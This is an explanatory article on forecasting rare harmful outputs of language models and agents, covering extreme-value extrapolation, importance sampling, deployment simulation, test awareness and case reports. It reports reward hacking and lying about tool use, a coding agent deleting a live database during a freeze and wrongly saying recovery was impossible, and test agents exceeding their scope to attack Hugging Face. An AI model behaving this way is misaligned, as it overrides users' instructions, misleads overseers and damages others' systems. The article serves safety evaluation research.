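Suppose a model answers n test queries and none of the answers is harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model gives no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 queries, its rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That rate would produce three million harmful answers in a billion queries. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the tester would need three billion queries with no harmful answers.

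Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal problems that a single answer does not. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, using another language model to judge the answers. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, which had the lowest rates of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

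Some of this rise may come from mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests. Even so, the results show that comparing models on a few samples can mislead. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

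Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one fixed query, sampled once, produces a given behaviour. A single answer is either harmful or not, but an elicitation probability can be one in a million or one in ten thousand. A test without a single harmful answer can therefore still show which queries came closest to producing one. The method forecasts how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases:

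1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query. The tester can sample many answers and count the harmful ones, or use the model's token probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share S of test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth highest.
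4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n reaches, and convert that score back to a probability.

In the last step S equals 1/n, so log S is −log n. Substituting this into the line gives

−log n = aψ + b, and therefore ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper prints log n − b instead of log n + b. This appears to be a slip, because the printed version does not pass through the points used to fit the line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the formula with the plus sign. The forecast probability is then

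p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Under this law, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor, where p is the highest elicitation probability among the queries. If p is one in a million among 100 queries and one in ten thousand among 1,000, then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again.

| Number of queries | −log p | Score ψ | Highest elicitation probability |
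|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Someone who assumed that the probability would keep growing a hundredfold at each step would have forecast 100% for 100,000 queries, instead of 1.7%. The 1.7% forecast still depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest probability among 100 queries had been one in 100,000, the forecast would have been about 0.3%.

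The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima such as floods and record temperatures. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, under which log S is nearly a straight line at high scores. They support this choice by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, but do not prove that elicitation probabilities must follow a Gumbel distribution.

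The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the example with 100,000 queries, the forecast for the worst query is 1.7%, but the aggregate risk is roughly 10%, because many queries with small probabilities can together carry more risk than the worst one.

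### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives 86% for forecasts that extrapolate from 900 queries to 90,000.

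The researchers used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all test queries, including the many ordinary ones. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 2 means a forecast was off by a factor of 100.

| What they forecast | Straight-line method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
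| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is large for a method whose forecasts are within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. An overseer who receives a single forecast cannot tell whether it is among that 28%.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, and the baseline's in 72%. Schwarzer and Niekum show that even a perfect estimate of the score that one query in n reaches would be below the actual maximum among n queries about 63% of the time. Because 34% is well below this rate, the straight-line method seems to overestimate risk. They attribute this to fitting the line to a small number of top scores.

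Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

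In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option gave it more power, kept it running or copied its weights elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no prompt in the test set had made the model favour the unwanted option, the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. The forecasts' advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where an overseer most needs them. A model may also behave differently with real tools than in a questionnaire.

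No experiment came close to a billion queries. The longest forecasts of aggregate risk went up to 500,000 queries, and the researchers had to reuse queries to simulate deployments of that size. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, since this only requires extrapolating further along the same line, but checking whether the line stays straight that far would take a very large number of queries.

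### When the test set misses a kind of failure

A line fitted to one kind of failure can badly mispredict another. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this with a reinforcement-learned agent that had to reach a goal on a small grid. Most grids had no traps, but about 1.5 in every 1,000 had many. A test set of 100 grids has an 86% chance of containing no grids with traps, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, it provides no evidence of the failures that matter most, and the forecast is likely to be too low.

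They found the same problem in a language model that had to keep a password secret. In one example, the line put the worst prompt's chance of extracting the password at 35%, but the true figure was 93%.

The researchers propose training the model until the forecasts fit, but a model can meet this objective by becoming worse. In their illustrative case, training made the forecast very accurate but raised the worst prompt's chance of success to 98%. For the main experiments, they therefore blocked updates that would increase the risk on any task.

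Training with this safeguard cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold in the password game, whereas ordinary training against leaks cut it less than 20-fold. On the grids, the two kinds of training improved the forecast about equally, by 14 and 15 times. These were small experiments with artificial failures, and the language model had only 0.6 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum also examined several scores on real chatbot conversations and found that the shape of the extremes varied greatly between scores, so an overseer should check the fit separately for each behaviour.

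### Making rare answers common

Extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and very small probabilities take a long time to measure by repeated sampling. Importance sampling is a standard way to save time. The tester samples from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights the results to correct for the difference:

estimate = average of h(x) · p(x) / q(x)

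Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the second model.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples. The second model gives harmful answers half the time, and each one is 5,000 times as likely as it is under the original model. About 250 of 500 samples from the second model will be harmful. The tester counts each as 1/5,000, so the estimate is (250 / 5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

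Angell and colleagues make the second model by adding a fixed set of numbers to the original model's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. The two models must otherwise stay similar, because if they differ too much, a few answers with huge weights can dominate the estimate. One way to keep them similar is to have the second model write only the first few tokens and the original model finish the answer.

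The researchers used these estimates to measure the effect of wording. They had a language model paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times. The paraphrases were not designed to trick the models under test, but they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the probability from about one in a million to 19%.

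They then used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the split was random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups. The result supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar requests more than forecasts about new requests.

The second, unsafe model must also be able to fail in every way the original can. If the original has a harmful habit that the second model almost never shows, the estimate will usually leave it out. Schwarzer and Niekum note that building a suitable second model generally requires the knowledge the tester is looking for.

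Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they blend it with the original in a series of different proportions, combining the two models' scores at each token. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extrapolate to the original model, assuming that the logarithm of the compliance rate changes linearly with the original's share of the blend. For example, if a blend with 60% of the original complies 10% of the time and one with 70% complies 1% of the time, the forecast for the original model is one in 100,000.

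Angell and colleagues' main claim is that their method needs 30 times fewer rollouts (sampled answers) than testing the original model directly. They took requests that Qwen3 4B had refused 100 times in a row and measured how well each method separated those it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. This tests only how well a method ranks the requests, so it does not show that the estimated rates are accurate. The new method also beat importance sampling, but in that comparison the second model was the version with refusals removed, without the adjustments they had used to keep the two models similar.

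*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from physics that does not require a second model. The software cuts a finished text at some point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new text by a rule that favours the property under study. Many repetitions produce a collection of unusual texts, and the software corrects for the rule's bias when it calculates how often the model would normally produce them.

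Dorman and colleagues tested their method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, looking for stories that were unusually hard to read. According to the conference page for *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generated texts were enough to study properties that should occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Estimates for the rarest texts still changed considerably as sampling continued, so the researchers treat them as probably correct only to the order of magnitude.

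Readability suits this technique because it varies gradually, which lets the software move towards harder texts in small steps. Many harmful actions, such as deleting backups, either happen or do not, so a tester would need another measure that rises as the agent gets closer to the action.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically give more of the budget to unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful. This avoids building a second model, but the tester has to recognise which unfinished answers are likely to become harmful.

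| Method | What the overseer needs | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Test queries that resemble those in use | Forecasts for up to 900 times as many queries in the main test |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights and a suitable unsafe version | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | A less safe version and the token scores of both models | Up to 30 times fewer samples for ranking requests |
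| Repeated rewriting (Dorman and colleagues) | The model's outputs and a graded measure of the behaviour | Much rarer texts for about the same number of generated tokens |

### Rare inputs to a deterministic model

A behaviour can also be rare because few inputs trigger it. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied this case in small language models with one to four layers that always picked the most likely token. They tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would lead to a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

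They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with activation extrapolation, which does not need to find any. One version of activation extrapolation records the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 1,000 records into a million artificial ones, and the method then counts how many of those would produce the token. It treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

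Importance sampling was more accurate on average. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the scoring procedure first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them.

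Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of a rare event by splitting the path to it into stages. If each of nine stages has a 10% chance of following from the one before, the event has a one-in-a-billion chance, and the tester only has to measure the nine larger probabilities. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the best version of activation extrapolation on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalised much more, as an overseer worried about a catastrophe may prefer.

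ARC still sees a use for methods that do not search for examples. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of digits that looks random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen string, but we can easily calculate how rare that string is by treating the output as random. Testers might face a similar problem with a model that misbehaved only after a secret trigger. The experiments with single tokens and tiny models are far from solving it.

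### Unfamiliar queries and unrecognised harm

All these estimates depend on a grader, the person or program that decides which answers are harmful. If the grader recognises only half of the harmful answers, a test of n queries that finds none leaves an upper bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n. If it never recognises a certain kind of harm, h(x) is zero for every example of it, and the estimate stays at zero however many samples the tester draws. For example, a grader that reads only an agent's final report would miss deleted backups that the report doesn't mention. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways that evade detection.

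Importance sampling is also harder to apply to agents. Angell and colleagues tested it on single answers from models that do not write out reasoning first. They explain how to extend it to longer conversations, but the extension requires a model of how the user would reply. The extension also multiplies the weights from every turn, so small differences between the original model and its unsafe version can build up over a long task.

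Even a perfect grader assesses only the answers to the test queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 comes from a group of users whom the test left out, and 10% of these queries produce a harmful answer. A billion queries would then lead to 10,000 harmful answers that the forecast did not include. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and people may find new uses for a model. They suggest taking test queries from earlier use or a small beta test. A developer can also replay real conversations with the new model.

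## Forecasts checked against deployed models

A developer can replay real conversations with a new model and later compare the results with real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI for the reasoning models in ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They used this method, called deployment simulation, to predict rates, such as how many replies in 100,000 will contain hateful content.

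### From old conversations to a scored forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Sample conversations at random from recent use of the current model. Keep each one up to a message from the user and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Write and freeze the instructions for a grader, here a language model, for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of simulated replies that it flags is the forecast.
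5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

OpenAI's standard test, Challenging Prompts, uses real requests that earlier models handled badly, so testers don't have to guess which requests will cause trouble. The test shows how a new model handles hard cases, but the model fails much more often on it than on the requests of all users.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users would respond to the new model. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

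The last step checks whether the forecast matches what the grader flags after release, not whether the grader is accurate. If the grader misses half of the misbehaviour in both the simulation and real use, the predicted and observed rates can still match exactly.

### How blind the forecasts were

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, employees, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and conversations with attached files. The forecasts covered 20 categories of behaviour, including disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results.

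For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made the forecasts after the real rates were available. For GPT-5.4, they preregistered their forecasts and statistical tests, filing them on a public site before looking at the results. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

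They therefore claim only that the forecasts were "outcome-blinded", not that they were made before release. The public record shows when they filed the forecasts, but outsiders have to trust that nobody had seen the results by then.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The other estimated rates from Challenging Prompts, using the past relation between test scores and real rates, and covered only nine categories. To score a forecast p against K flagged replies out of N, they used

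score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the real count was less surprising under the forecast. They then calculated the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real results did. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05.

| Version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts | p-value against "same rate as the last model" | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
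|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with two errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues found two errors after they had seen the results. One made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been. The other was a copying mistake that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268. Both errors made the researchers' own method, the simulation, look better than it should have. Because the corrections came so late, the researchers do not treat the final comparison with Challenging Prompts as confirmation of their hypothesis.

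The simulation did not forecast rates significantly better, in any version, than assuming they would stay the same as the last model's. An overseer therefore has no good evidence that the simulation's forecasts are better than this assumption when averaged over all the categories.

### Large changes and exact rates

The simulation was much better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation gave the right direction for 12 of them and Challenging Prompts for seven. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect test score, so the test could not predict any change.

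Nine of the 13 large changes came from the forecasts made in hindsight. The other four were for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in only 8 of 14 cases, while Challenging Prompts was right in 9. The Decoder reported the simulation's 92% success rate on large changes but did not mention that the simulation had failed to beat the assumption of no change.

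The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

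The simulation forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while an overseer who assumed no change would have missed it. But assuming no change would have given better forecasts for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. The simulation was closer to the real rate than the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less, and the overseer doesn't know before release which categories will change.

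Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But any forecast will have a high correlation if it reflects that some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

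### The calculator that looked like a search

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI regards this as reward hacking, or earning reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

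Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the method can find new problems. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.1's release in hindsight, their automated audit found this behaviour, so they conclude that it would have alerted OpenAI before the release. However, they already knew about the behaviour, and it was fairly common. They call this limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

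They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes the audit would detect any new behaviour that appears at least ten times among 700,000 conversations.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, for example in how its tools work. It can also be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on older ones. This gives three rates:

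- A is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast.
- B is its simulated rate on its own conversations.
- C is its real rate.

The forecast's error is then

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A/B is the effect of using old conversations, and B/C is the effect of an unrealistic environment. If A is 15, B is 10 and C is 20, the old conversations make the forecast 50% too high and the environment halves it, so the forecast is only 25% too low. A forecast can therefore be accurate even when it contains two larger errors, because they partly cancel.

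For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

This is good news for the method, because developers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. They can also measure the environment's effect before a release by simulating the current model on its own conversations. But all the models in the study belonged to one series, and a model with major new abilities might attract very different requests.

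Rates also changed from week to week with the same model, and for a typical category these changes were larger than the change from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly changes. Forecasts based on newer conversations might be better, but a single rate for the whole release can still be wrong for a particular week.

### Whether the model notices the test

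A model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use, which would make the forecast of bad behaviour too low. To measure this risk, the researchers had GPT-5.2 produce replies in real conversations, simulated conversations and ordinary tests, then had separate copies of it judge which replies came from tests. They also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

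| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8% to 76% |

The judges mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The simulation therefore avoids most of the clues that let a model recognize an ordinary test. The researchers did not make the same forecasts with and without these clues, so the figures do not show how much avoiding them improved the forecasts. The measure of metagaming also depends on the model's written reasoning, so it would miss a suspicion the model did not write down.

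Awareness of being tested was slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors explain the difference, because a model sometimes starts to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. If so, the environment can affect a forecast by changing both what the model can do and whether it thinks it is being tested.

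### Agents and imitated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. It is often impossible to restore all those files and websites to their state at the time. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the damage that overseers are trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this model writes the result that the real tool would probably have returned. They tested the idea on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, and gave the imitator four aids:

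- *The original run.* If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the imitator can return the same result, including any error.
- *The code as it was at the time.* The imitator can run commands on a copy and report what happens.
- *Past tool calls and their results.* These show what a particular tool's replies usually look like.
- *Read-only access to network services.* The imitator can look things up without changing anything.

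In a test of realism, a version of GPT-5.4 saw the start of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to choose the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs when the simulation used none of the aids and in 49.5% when it used all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that GPT-5.4 could not tell the endings apart, but a person or a stronger model might. It also doesn't show that the simulation gives the right rates of misbehaviour. To check the rates, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks and compared the results with what it had done. The rates were only just within the margin of error.

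The original run is also less useful when the new agent takes a very different path. If the old agent never tried to delete the backups, its record does not include the result of trying. The imitator may then have to invent the results of the actions that an overseer most wants to know about.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since included simulated rates in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies would count as harassment before any other safeguards took effect. It called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases.

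OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does not check those forecasts, because OpenAI had since changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison impossible. OpenAI says it will try to make such checks possible for future models. Publishing forecasts does little to show whether they can be trusted unless the developer keeps its method stable between forecast and measurement.

OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, with a simulation of GPT-5.5. If the simulations understate both models' rates by the same factor, the ratio between them is still correct. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses to mental health problems would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI's test for such changes can give a false positive in up to one in ten comparisons where nothing has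 changed, so one or two of the reported changes may be due to chance.

The simulation itself seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI found no calculator hacking in the simulation of Sol. These results are encouraging, but the same kind of forecast was badly wrong for GPT-5.4.

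OpenAI also simulated Sol's work as a coding agent inside the company. The simulation showed more cases of severe misbehaviour from Sol than from GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines severe misbehaviour as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of Sol's real work found increases of similar size. This is the most direct support so far for using the method on agents. However, the simulation did not rely only on the old model's work, because some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of Sol.

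By September, the method had produced a more favourable forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the monitor raised about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. However, Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, so if the monitor relies on that reasoning, some of the drop may be due to misbehaviour it failed to detect. Checking real use with the same monitor would not settle the question, because it could miss the same kinds of misbehaviour there.

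### Conversations that anyone can replay

OpenAI itself produced the forecasts, chose the graders and measured the results. Preregistration limited how far the researchers could adjust their claims afterwards, and they reported results unfavourable to their method. But outsiders cannot repeat the main test, because the conversations are private.

The researchers therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting their chats be published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would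 give 50%.

Outside auditors usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, analysed five models and found that hiding the reasoning most harmed forecasts of concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, because a grader that sees only a confident answer cannot easily tell whether the model had doubts.

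On WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use. But forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Public chats can therefore help auditors estimate common problems in chatbots, but they are a poor basis for forecasts about agents.

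Public data also allows comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer was misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes test conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. The researchers are unsure whether ordinary chats reveal a tendency towards serious misbehaviour or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but this does not rule out a shared bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model. Nor does agreement between the two tests show that either one predicts how the other companies' models behave in real use.

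### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting the rates afterwards, much as importance sampling does with a model's answers. Like the extreme-value forecasts of Jones and colleagues, this method still needs test conversations that could lead to the failure. If a new model can use a tool that the old one never had, replaying old conversations may never prompt it to misuse that tool. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and other tests aimed at specific dangers.

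## Case reports of actions that overseers did not expect

Some failures become known only when a system does something its overseers neither tested for nor expected. The system may take that action rarely, or it may take it often under conditions that nobody had tried.

### A move with odds of 1 in 10,000

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, AlphaGo's move 37 was so unusual that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake.

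AlphaGo included a network trained on records of human games, which estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a person would play this move. That was not the chance that AlphaGo would play it, because the network only suggested candidate moves. A search then looked ahead, estimated how likely each candidate was to lead to a win, and chose the strongest. Since the search did not pick moves at random using the network's probabilities, a second search from the same position would quite likely have chosen the same move.

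The move was therefore rare in human play but probably not in AlphaGo's. People could not foresee it from their own knowledge of Go, which fits Vinge's principle. Someone with a copy of AlphaGo could probably have foreseen the move by running the program on the same position.

### Agents that found another way to score

Later in 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers expected the agent to finish the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20% more on average than human players.

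The trained agent normally circled, so an overseer could have discovered this by watching one run. Before training, an overseer could have predicted it by comparing the points for circling with the points for racing, but only if they had thought of circling.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, described in 2019, show why watching an agent once may not be enough to predict its later actions. Hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned one when they saw a hider. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the arena to look over the walls of the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents move a box they were holding even while standing on it.

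An overseer watching the agents would have seen no box riding after 300 million games, but would have seen it often at 400 million. By about 460 million games, the hiders had learned to lock all the boxes first. An overseer could not have predicted box riding from the rewards and would have had to test the simulator itself, for example by checking what an agent on top of a box could do.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

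In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted the app's live database, which contained records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrote that restoring the data was impossible, but Lemkin restored it.

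Without reruns from just before the deletion, this one session is not enough to estimate how likely the agent was to delete the database. The agent said afterward that it had panicked, but that may not be what caused the deletion.

Lemkin already had reason to doubt that the agent would follow an instruction, because he had complained that it made changes he had not asked for and invented data. The agent's permissions were a clearer warning, since an agent that can write to a live database can also damage it. Replit's chief executive said that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, which protects the live data however often agents attempt unwanted deletions.

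### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI expected each agent to work alone, without internet access, and the instructions allowed it to exploit only the specified flaw. Instead, hundreds of agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got in by combining login details exposed online with previously unknown software flaws.

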